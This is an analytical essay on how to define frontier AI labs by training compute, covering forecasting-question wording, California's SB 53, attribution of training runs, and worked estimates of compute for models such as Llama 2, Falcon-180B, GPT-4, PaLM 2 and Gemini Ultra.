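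The rule in Sempere (2023), *AI safety forecasting questions*, has an explicit time limit. It defines a "leading lab" as one that has, within the last two years, performed a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at the time of the run. Several people at Arb Research, a research consultancy, wrote the questions. According to *Metaculus launches Future of AI series*, Will Aldred, an analyst at Metaculus, later adapted some of them for a series on the site. Metaculus has therefore hosted questions about both "frontier labs" and "leading labs", and a reader who treats the terms as synonyms could be comparing quite different groups.

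With the phrase "at the time of the run", the rule compares each run with the largest one at that time, so a lab drops off the list only when the two-year limit passes, not when a rival later trains a larger model. Suppose a developer's one large run used 2 × 10^24 FLOP and came out just after GPT-4 in March 2023. Under the factor-of-ten rule, the developer would have qualified until December 2023, when Gemini Ultra raised the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. As a "leading lab", it would have qualified until about March 2025.

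A run with only a hundredth of the record's compute still counts for the full two years. If the record grows 4.5-fold a year, the run will have a two-thousandth of the record's compute by the end of that period, and hardly anyone would describe its developer as leading. The time limit is a good idea, but a band of two orders of magnitude is far too wide to combine with it.

### What to add up

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators count pretraining and leave out fine-tuning. They explain that the scaling laws linking compute to performance describe the large initial run, and that a regulator who included fine-tuning would have to measure the model's compute again after every update. The choice barely affects a list for 2023, but it matters more for later models, as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

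California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes afterward. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

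Two parts of this definition would also improve a forecaster's rule. The developer must have supplied the computing power for the training, so a small company that downloads a large model and fine-tunes it doesn't become a frontier developer because of the compute used in the original run. California also counts integer operations along with floating-point ones, so a company can't get under the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. Sempere's list handles the related problem of numerical precision by counting an operation on two 8-bit numbers and an operation on two 64-bit numbers as one FLOP each, although the 8-bit operation is much less work for a chip.

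Under California's definition, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a large enough training run, whether or not it ever releases the model. The company knows its own plans, but a forecaster couldn't use this start date because outsiders would usually learn months late that a company had qualified.

The rule should also specify which kinds of model count. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) includes models in any domain, from language to biology. That causes no problem with a fixed threshold, but a relative rule should compare general-purpose models only with each other, to exclude outliers such as AlphaGo Zero.

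### Who decides, and what happens if they change their minds

The RAND question is the most carefully worded of these. Forecasters estimate the chance that American and non-American developers will each train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. A developer's own statement takes precedence over anyone else's estimate. If there is no statement, the answer is based on Epoch AI's figure. If Epoch has also stopped publishing estimates, RAND Forecasting Initiative staff will consult experts or other research organizations.

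The question also has rules for late information. When a model comes out without a compute figure, the staff wait for Epoch's estimate. If the model qualifies, they date the answer to the model's publication and ignore forecasts made after that day. If a model published before the question opened in September 2025 turns out to have passed 10^27, they void the question.

These rules will almost always give one answer, but it may be wrong. Epoch's confidence labels have no effect, so an estimate labeled speculative counts as much as one labeled confident. Putting developers' statements first makes sense because developers know the true number, but they may have reason to overstate it if they are raising money, or to understate it if they are close to a legal threshold.

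A question writer can instead let a panel decide. Many of the questions on Sempere's list are worded in terms of a "resolution council" that would give its best judgment when the facts were unclear. This makes almost any question answerable, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgment as well as the events themselves.

Relying on a single authority is riskier, and one Metaculus question seems to show why. In February 2024, Metaculus opened *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), a question on whether the government would find before 2026 that someone had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters thought it 90% likely. Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, so it has no Yes or No outcome.

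Metaculus gives no reason for the annulment, but on the same day it resolved *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) as Yes. That question was whether a president would revoke or materially amend Executive Order 14110, which an official text from the end of January in the Federal Register (2025) calls "revoked". The annulled question most likely depended on the order's reporting requirement, and once that ended, no official body remained to make the determination. This is an inference from the dates, though a fairly safe one.

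In February 2025, a month after the annulment, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The forecasters were apparently right about how fast training compute would grow. A question about what Epoch AI estimated, with a fallback like RAND's, would have resolved Yes.

A relative rule must also specify which estimate of the record training run to use, because estimates can be revised. If new evidence doubled GPT-4's figure, a lab with a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would drop off the list for early 2023. Using the estimates available on the date in question gives a final answer quickly but preserves early mistakes. Using the best later estimates is more accurate, but the answer is never final unless the rule also sets a closing date for evidence. Later estimates are better for a list of the frontier labs of 2023, because outsiders knew so little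 about the largest run at the time.

### Whose run it was

Knowing exactly how much compute a model used doesn't settle which organization gets credit for it. OpenAI designed and trained GPT-4, and Microsoft supplied the computers and much of the money. The April 2023 list includes both companies, but Manifold's copy gives no reason for including Microsoft. Microsoft may be there because of Megatron-Turing NLG, a large language model it built with Nvidia in 2021, but then Nvidia had the same claim to a place, and it isn't in either group. If Microsoft qualified because it hosted OpenAI's training, every cloud company that rents chips to a frontier lab would also be a frontier lab, which can't be what most people mean.

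Epoch AI treats the two as separate developers. When its staff searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, they checked Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance most thoroughly because these companies were known to have access to enough hardware. They counted Google DeepMind as part of Google. Anthropic isn't among the seven, so a list of companies known to have enough hardware can differ from a list of frontier labs.

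The rule should say whether a merged lab inherits its predecessors' models. Google combined its Brain team with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind in April 2023, little more than a week before the date of the Metaculus list. The new unit can hardly have completed a large run of its own in that time, so whoever made the list must have credited it with its predecessors' models. That is sensible, but unless the rule makes it explicit, a merger could be counted as the founding of a new lab. In one question listed beside the count question by dschwarz and colleagues, forecasters predict how many new labs will become leading labs within two years of their founding. In November 2025 they gave 45% to two or three such labs and 41% to none or one, so a single disputed case could change which answer is correct.

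Compute is even harder to assign when a consortium trained the model. BLOOM, a 2022 language model that Hugging Face coordinated with more than a thousand outside researchers and trained on a French public supercomputer, is probably why Hugging Face is among the near misses. Crediting every participant with the full compute would make dozens of universities candidates, while dividing it among them could leave a very large model with no frontier developer. If one organization led the work, crediting that organization is a fair compromise.

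The RAND question's nationality filters also leave a gap. Its instructions for searching Epoch's database set the country filter to "is exactly" United States for American models and "none of" United States for the others. A model listed under both the United States and France would appear in neither group.

A wording that settles most of these points for 2023 could run as follows:

> A developer is a frontier lab on a given date if it has released or announced a general-purpose model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest such model released or announced by then. Compute includes all training the developer did before release. Compute figures come from the developer or, if it gives none, from Epoch AI's central estimate, and are the latest available on a stated closing date. A company and its subsidiaries count as one developer, which is credited with the runs of any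 lab it absorbs. A joint run counts for the organizations that led it, but not for those that only supplied chips or money.

Under this wording, GPT-4 does not count toward Microsoft, which has to qualify with its own model or one it jointly led. Google counts as a single developer, and the models from both its former labs count toward it.

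## Estimating training compute when the developer gives details

A developer that doesn't publish its total training compute may still publish enough details to estimate it. The counting method uses the number of parameters and the amount of training data, while the hardware method uses the chips and how long they ran. Both methods can be applied to Meta's Llama 2 70B and to Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, which were two of the largest openly released models of 2023. Comparing the results shows how much to trust each method.

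### The counting method

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, a process called the forward pass. In each layer, the computer multiplies the incoming numbers by parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter requires about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token.

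Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the parameters. It makes two calculations for each layer. One finds how much each parameter contributed to the error. The other finds how much each of the layer's inputs contributed, which the computer needs to know before it can move back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs 4N and the two passes together cost 6N. For a model trained on D tokens,

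C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The formula is usually credited to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The factor of two for the backward pass is an approximation. Epoch AI found that the ratio of backward to forward operations can range from 1 to 3 but stays close to 2 for deep networks trained on large batches of data. The first layer lowers the ratio slightly because there is no earlier layer to pass an error back to. Updating the parameters raises it, but only once per batch, and Adam, a standard update method, takes about 18 operations per parameter. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used batches of 4 million tokens, so each parameter took part in about 24 million other operations between updates, and the 18 hardly matter.

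The formula also assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters are in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N should include only the active experts and the parts of the model that every token uses, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates its compute 20-fold, which is more than the full width of a factor-of-ten band.

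### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is usually attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones in the same passage. Those comparisons use no parameters, so 2N doesn't count them. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that they add 2 × layers × passage length × layer width operations per token to a forward pass. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that Falcon-180B has 80 layers, each 14,848 numbers wide, and was trained on passages of 2,048 tokens. Attention therefore adds about 4.9 billion operations per token to the 360 billion that 2N gives, or 1.4%. That number rises with passage length, and a run that used passages a hundred times as long throughout would need more than twice the compute that the formula gives.

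Other omissions are smaller. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a full count of operations for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the result of 6 × N × D. Full counts can differ by about as much. The same paper's total for Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, is 9% higher than the total Gopher's developers first published.

The formula can be far off for very small models with unusual shapes. *Don't be lazy* (2025) includes a model with 50 million parameters, excluding embeddings, spread over 63 layers that are each only 256 numbers wide. A full count of its compute gives 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly three times the formula's estimate. Such gaps matter to researchers who fit scaling laws to small models. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the exponent of the fitted law ranged from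 0.065 to 0.074 depending on the compute formula. But *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that the compute for a forward pass approaches 2N per token as models grow, and any serious candidate for a list of frontier labs trains models large enough for the formula to work.

The formula also leaves out recomputation, which some developers use to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and these developers recompute them instead of storing them. Recomputing the entire forward pass would raise the compute per token from 6N to 8N, a third more, without changing the finished model. Ignoring this extra work makes developers easier to compare. When training Falcon, TII recomputed only some steps that take little compute.

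Later training stages need their own calculation. For fine-tuning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the same formula, where D is the number of tokens in the fine-tuning data times the number of passes over them. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token. The model first generates an answer, which takes one forward pass. A reference copy then evaluates the answer, which takes another, and the model trains on it at the usual 6N. The total is about 10N per generated token if the reference copy is the same size as the model.

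### The hardware method

The hardware method estimates how much arithmetic the chips actually did:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization.

Developers often combine the number of chips and the training time into chip-hours, which they usually call GPU hours. One chip running for ten hours and ten chips running for one hour both count as ten chip-hours.

The peak speed depends on the number format, because a chip can do more operations per second on numbers stored in fewer bits. The A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s is for 16-bit formats such as bfloat16, which TII used for Falcon. Nvidia rates the chip at 19.5 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If a developer doesn't name the format, Epoch AI suggests assuming 16-bit for large models from companies, because training them is expensive enough to justify the engineering effort of using the faster format.

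Utilization is the hardest part to estimate. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips, and the work never divides perfectly among thousands of them. Epoch AI puts typical utilization at 30–50% for large runs. Its older guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, gives examples on both sides of that range, from about 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. The range should hold for runs much larger than those of 2023. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) predicts that moving data between chips will start to reduce utilization significantly in three-month runs above about 10^28 FLOP.

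Epoch AI prefers counting operations when both methods are possible, because hardware utilization is usually a guess. Assuming 50% utilization instead of 30% raises the hardware estimate by a factor of 1.7. Published parameter and token counts leave much less room for error. Epoch AI still recommends using both methods as a check. When it did so for a few models, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. The hardware method is also the fallback when a model's design is too complicated or too poorly described to count its operations.

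### Llama 2 70B and Falcon-180B

Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on 2.0 trillion tokens. The counting method gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.0 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

They also report 1,720,320 hours on A100 chips. At the 16-bit peak, the chips could have done

1,720,320 × 3,600 × (312 × 10^12) ≈ 1.93 × 10^24 FLOP.

The two methods agree exactly if utilization was 43%.

Almazrouei and colleagues report that Falcon-180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. A news report, The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023), says the training took about 7 million chip-hours.

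| | Llama 2 70B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|
| Counting method | 8.4 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Hardware method at 30% utilization | 5.8 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Hardware method at 50% utilization | 9.7 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Utilization at which the methods agree | 43% | 48% |

The two methods agree well. Assuming 40% utilization, without knowing the token counts, would have given an estimate 8% too low for Llama 2 and 17% too low for Falcon. Neither model's range crosses the threshold of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, one-tenth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, so the choice of method wouldn't have changed either developer's status.

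The smaller Llama 2 models give similar results. The same calculation implies utilization of 41% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 38% for 13 billion and 35% for 34 billion. Meta's figures for the 34-billion-parameter model assume chips limited to 350 watts instead of 400, which may partly explain why it has the lowest utilization.

Falcon's 48% utilization is a little surprising, because TII rented its chips from Amazon's cloud, where the connections between chips had a quarter of the bandwidth of those in the best clusters. But Almazrouei and colleagues found that bandwidth had only a limited effect on speed. The figure of 7 million chip-hours is also rounded, and if the true value were 7.5 million, utilization would be 45%.

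TII published a total of 43,500 petaflop-days for Falcon-180B. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the total comes to 3.76 × 10^24 FLOP. That is within 1% of the counting estimate. TII's totals for the two smaller Falcon models also match 6 × N × D to within 1%, so TII almost certainly used the same formula, and the agreement isn't independent evidence.

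Reported chip-hours are a much more reliable basis for an estimate than a number of chips and a pair of dates. TII used "up to" 4,096 chips, and its model card, *Falcon-180B*, dates the start of training to early 2023. If all 4,096 chips had run for the eight months from January to the release in September, they would have used about 24 million chip-hours, more than three times the reported figure. Running together, they would have reached the reported figure in only 71 days.

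### Checking a published total: Inflection-2

Inflection AI, the startup behind the chatbot Pi, announced that it had trained its second large model with about 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips (*Inflection-2*, November 22, 2023). Epoch AI uses that figure and labels it "high-precision". The figure is about half Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

The announcement doesn't give a parameter count, a token count or a training time. Without the first two, we can't use the counting method to check the total. We can still use the hardware method to estimate how long the run should have taken, and then check whether Inflection AI had that much time.

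The H100's peak is about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit. Inflection AI used "fp8 mixed precision", which means the chips did some of the work in 8-bit and the rest in longer formats, so the right peak to use is between the two. 5,000 chips would need 78 days to do 10^25 operations at the 16-bit peak and 30% utilization, or 23 days at the 8-bit peak and 50% utilization.

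Inflection AI probably had more time than that. Its cluster had just over 3,500 H100s on June 27, according to the company's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023). Training ended the week before the November announcement, according to Maginative's *Inflection Unveils Inflection-2, Claims New AI Model Outperforms Rivals*. If the run started only after the cluster had grown to 5,000 chips, it could have lasted up to about 140 days.

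The published total is therefore plausible, but the check is weak. In 140 days, the same chips could have done as much as 6 × 10^25 operations at the 8-bit peak and 50% utilization, so the check would rule out a false claim of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 3 × 10^25. Inflection AI also rounded its figure, which makes little difference to a factor-of-ten rule but means outsiders can't tell whether the run was slightly above or below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

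### Common errors

When both methods are possible, many mistakes show up in the implied utilization, which is the counted operations divided by what the chips could have done at peak speed. A result far outside 30–50% is a reason to check the inputs.

| Mistake | Implied utilization |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, no mistake | 43% |
| Llama 2 70B, each multiply-add counted as one operation | 22% |
| Llama 2 70B, A100 peak with sparsity | 22% |
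| Llama 2 70B, ordinary 32-bit A100 peak | about 700% |
| Llama 2 70B, chip-hours for all four model sizes | 23% |
| Falcon-180B, no mistake | 48% |
| Falcon-180B, 1 trillion tokens instead of 3.5 trillion | 14% |

Chips usually do a multiplication and the addition that follows it in a single instruction, called a multiply-add, which some software counts as one operation. Nvidia, in its chip ratings, and Epoch AI both count it as two. Counting it as one gives 3 × N × D, half the correct total.

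**Number formats.** Using the A100's 32-bit peak for a 16-bit run makes the hardware estimate 16 times too low. This mistake is easy to spot when a token count is available, because the chips can appear to have run at 700% of their peak, which is impossible. Using the 624 trillion FLOP/s that Nvidia also lists for 16-bit arithmetic is a subtler mistake. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the rated speed by skipping some of the multiplications by zero. According to Epoch AI, sparsity matters only for running a finished model, so the estimate should use 312 trillion FLOP/s.

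An implied utilization of 22% doesn't show which mistake someone made, or even that there was one, since GPT-3's real utilization was about 25%.

D is the number of tokens the model processed, so a dataset of 1 trillion tokens counts as 3 trillion if the model went through it three times. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual, defines dataset size without repeats and measures it in words for language models. Anyone using that number in the formula has to convert it to tokens and multiply by the number of passes. Meta repeated some of its more factual sources when training Llama 2, but its 2.0 trillion tokens already include the repeats, so counting them again would overstate D.

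The text of Falcon-180B's model card gives 3.5 trillion training tokens, but its table of data sources adds up to only 1 trillion. A reader could conclude that the model went through the data three and a half times, or that the true total was 1 trillion. Almazrouei and colleagues report that TII used 3.5 trillion tokens and repeated none of them. The smaller Falcon-40B trained on 1 trillion, so TII probably copied the table from that model's card. Using the 1 trillion figure for Falcon-180B gives 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would wrongly put the model below the cutoff of one-tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

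When a developer builds on a pretrained model, called a base model, an estimate may leave out the compute used to pretrain it. A low ratio of tokens to parameters is a better warning sign of this omission than implied utilization. Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama 2 70B on 10 billion tokens. The formula gives 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, half a percent of what Meta used for pretraining. The company's chip-hours also cover only the fine-tuning, so the two methods agree and implied utilization looks normal. But the ratio is about 0.14 tokens per parameter, compared with 29 for Llama 2 70B and 19 for Falcon-180B.

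Epoch AI counts the base model's training compute in a fine-tuned model's total and records the fine-tuning compute separately. That makes sense for describing the model, but a list of frontier labs should count only the training each developer did itself, as California's SB 53 does.

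## Estimating training compute when the developer gives none

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published neither the training compute of their best 2023 models nor enough details to calculate it. Two of those models, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, set the year's records for training compute, so the factor-of-ten threshold for 2023 depends on leaks, press reports and inferences from test scores.

### GPT-4

Most of what outsiders know about GPT-4's training comes from SemiAnalysis, a subscription newsletter about chips and AI. In July 2023, its article *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) gave subscribers the model's size, training data, hardware and cost. Patel and Wong credited "many sources" without naming any. The information soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023)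 lists the main details.

SemiAnalysis later gave the hardware numbers outside its paywall. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote that OpenAI had used about 20,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and put the total at about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. George Hotz, a programmer and startup founder, had given figures of 25,000 A100s for about 90 days and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a blog post, *A Really Big Computer* (2023).

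Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the hardware and the training time. Neither SemiAnalysis nor Hotz gave a utilization alongside these numbers, but we can work out what the estimate implies. At the A100's 16-bit peak, 20,000 chips running for 95 days could have done

20,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (312 × 10^12) ≈ 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch's figure is 41% of that. With 25,000 chips it would be 33%, and Hotz's total implies just under 50%. All three are within the usual range of 30–50%, so we can't tell from the reports which is right. The table lists the total for each combination, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

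| Chips and training time | 30% utilization | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 for 90 days | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 20,000 for 100 days | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 25,000 for 90 days | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 25,000 for 100 days | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

If the reports are roughly right, training GPT-4 took between 1.5 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch's estimate is off by at most a factor of 1.6.

The accuracy of the reports is harder to judge. OpenAI hadn't commented when The Decoder first covered the rumors, and Epoch AI describes its basis as "secondhand reporting". When Hotz described GPT-4's design in June 2023, Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming library PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same". His reply makes the rumor more believable, but he and Hotz may have heard it from the same people.

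A run of 90 to 100 days that ended in August 2022 would have started that spring. Cottier and colleagues date the release of Nvidia's next chip, the H100, to September 2022, so the A100 is the obvious choice. Epoch's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still used a training time of 90 to 100 days.

The leaked design allows a second estimate by the counting method. GPT-4 reportedly has about 1.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 16 experts of about 111 billion each. Two experts process each token, and OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens. Counting only the two active experts gives

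6 × (222 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

This leaves out the parts of the model that every token uses. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters add up to 1.78 trillion, which leaves about 24 billion of the 1.8 trillion total for those parts. Including them raises the estimate to 1.9 × 10^25. The remainder is very sensitive to rounding. If the true total were 1.85 trillion, the remainder would be about 74 billion and the estimate would be 2.3 × 10^25. Epoch's figure is within this range. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4 × 10^26, which is nearly seven times too high.

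Hotz's version of the design had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. The total parameter count is almost the same, but if two experts processed each token, the compute would be at least 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two methods agree, but SemiAnalysis supplied the inputs for both. Garbled figures probably wouldn't be this consistent. However, a competent analyst who knew the model's size and training data could have worked out a plausible cluster and training time, or used the cluster and time to work out a plausible size and amount of data. The leaked cost of $63 million isn't independent evidence either, because SemiAnalysis seems to have calculated it from the computing power and time.

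Epoch AI's extrapolation from GPT-3, which doesn't depend on the leak, gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 for March 2023. It is partly circular, because its growth rates come from data that included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, the researchers would have assumed growth of between three- and sevenfold a year, which gives about 6.5 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25. That makes 10^24 or 10^27 look very unlikely, but it doesn't narrow the range from the leak.

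Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 may be slightly low, based on a later statement by Inflection AI. The company reported that Inflection-2.5, from March 2024, used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the 10^25 Inflection AI had announced for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch assumes that the newer model used at least as much compute as the old one. If so, and if the 40% is accurate, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But Inflection AI presumably also had to rely on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute, so I wouldn't put much weight on this.

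### PaLM 2

Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023 without giving its size or the amount of training data. CNBC soon reported both from internal documents, and Google declined to comment. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* repeats the two numbers: 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. The counting method needs nothing else:

6 × (340 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

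Google's published details are consistent with the leak. In its technical report, the company described the largest PaLM 2 model as "significantly smaller" than the largest PaLM, but trained with more compute. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the estimate for PaLM 2.

The leaked numbers give 11 tokens per parameter, which is a little odd. Google advertised PaLM 2 as "compute-optimal", meaning that it had balanced the model's size against the amount of data to get the best result from its compute. The best-known recipe for this, from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Google may have found a different balance in its own tests, or one of the leaked numbers may be wrong. At a ratio of 20, the leaked token count would imply 180 billion parameters and 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, while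 the leaked parameter count would imply 6.8 trillion tokens and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Even the lowest of these is almost twice the threshold GPT-4 had set. This estimate is probably better than the one for GPT-4, because it comes from company documents and requires no guess about utilization.

### Inferring compute from test scores

When no details of a training run leak, the remaining evidence is the model's performance, which anyone with access can measure. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so a high score is evidence of a large training run. Benchmark imputation uses this relationship to estimate training compute from a model's scores. Epoch AI describes the procedure in its guide to estimation.

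It starts with models whose training compute is known, such as Meta's Llama 3, and their scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark, the analyst plots score against the logarithm of compute and fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Small models do badly, so the curve is flat at first. It then climbs through the middle and flattens again as scores approach 100%. In its simplest form the curve is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

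where s is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the point at which the curve passes 50%, and k is its steepness. A benchmark on which guessing earns points needs a slightly different curve that starts above zero.

The analyst then reads the curve backward. If the model with unknown compute has a score of s, its estimated compute is 10^x, with

x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k.

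Mertens and colleagues found that the log-odds of a correct answer on the exam MMLU-Pro rose by 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute. If the curve passes through 50% at 10^25 FLOP, a model that scored 60% would be at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Two extra points would raise the estimate by about a quarter at a score of 50%, but would double it at 90%. A single benchmark, especially an easy one, is therefore a poor guide to training compute.

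Epoch AI estimates compute separately from each benchmark on which the model has a score, then takes the median so that one strange result can't move the estimate very far. If there is other evidence, such as how many chips the developer had, Epoch AI combines it with this estimate.

The method was tested on models whose training compute was already known. Each test removed one model, or in one case a family of models, fitted the curves to the rest, and compared the estimate with the true figure. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25, and 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24.

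The estimates also depend on the choice of comparison models. When the staff left out all the Llama 3 models, the estimate for the 405B version rose to 4.6 × 10^25, nearly double the estimate when they left out only that version. The test also has only seven comparisons, and it uses 2024 models from developers that were fairly open about their training, so errors could easily be larger for a secretive lab's 2023 model.

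Another weakness is that the "known" figures include estimates. Epoch AI gives Mistral Large as an example of a model with known compute, but its figure was estimated from the cost of training.

### Where scores mislead

As DeepSeek-V2 shows, the main problem with imputation is that two labs can use the same compute and get models of quite different quality, because one has better data, a better design or better training methods. Imputation treats that difference in quality as a difference in compute, so it overestimates the compute used by efficient labs and underestimates the compute used by inefficient ones.

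Efficiency also improves over time, so comparing a new model with older ones will usually overestimate its training compute. To limit this error, Epoch AI fits its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, which it considers a fair comparison for the 2024 models it wanted to estimate, such as GPT-4o. It judged that imputation would overstate the compute of the later Gemini 2.0 Pro, so it gave no figure for that model.

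Fitting curves only to Llama 3 and its successors is less suitable for estimating the training compute of models from 2023. Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, and most labs were probably less efficient a year earlier, so the curves would tend to underestimate how much compute they used.

Training a small model on a large model's answers can also distort the estimate, because the small model then scores better than its own compute would suggest. Few developers have said specifically whether they did this, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has ruled it out for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes its imputed figure of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP somewhat more credible.

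Epoch AI doesn't use imputation for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The extra compute this takes raises their scores without adding to training compute. Their training also differs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later stages until developers found ways to scale up the later stages around September 2024. A curve fitted to ordinary models doesn't account for either difference. All the models considered for 2023 came out before these changes.

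Imputing a lab's training compute from its benchmark scores makes a compute test partly circular. People use training compute because they want a measure of the frontier that doesn't depend on benchmarks, but a lab with an imputed figure qualifies because its models did well on them. It would also be pointless to use that figure as evidence that compute predicts capability. Epoch AI warns against this and labels each estimate with its method so that researchers can remove the imputed ones.

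Removing them doesn't fully solve the problem, because scores also influence which models get an estimate. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, it found those from lesser-known labs by checking leaderboards for models that did at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. This search could have missed a lab that used 10^25 FLOP to train a bad model.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

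The estimate for Gemini Ultra, the record run of December 2023, uses both hardware and scores.

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), identifies the hardware without giving the total. Google trained the model on "a large fleet" of its own TPUv4 chips in several data centers, with the chips in groups of 4,096 called SuperPods. Two Google engineers, Jouppi and Swing (2023), in *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*, put the chip's 16-bit peak at 275 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, one SuperPod does

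4,096 × 86,400 × (275 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP per day.

Performing the 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates would take one SuperPod about 1,280 days, or 14 SuperPods about three months. SemiAnalysis reportedly put the fleet at 14 SuperPods, or about 57,000 chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had gathered 77,000 chips for Gemini, which would have needed 68 days.

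The largest unknown is how long Gemini Ultra's training run lasted. One month on the smaller fleet would come to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, three months on the same fleet to 5.0 × 10^25, and six months on the larger one to 1.3 × 10^26. We therefore can't tell from the hardware alone whether Gemini Ultra took less compute than GPT-4 or six times as much.

Utilization is a smaller source of uncertainty. *TPU v4* (2023), a paper on the chip, reports that PaLM ran at 57.8% of peak for 50 days. The same rate would raise all of these totals by almost half. But Gemini Ultra's chips had to exchange results between data centers, and Google kept some of them idle as spares, so a rate closer to 40% seems more likely.

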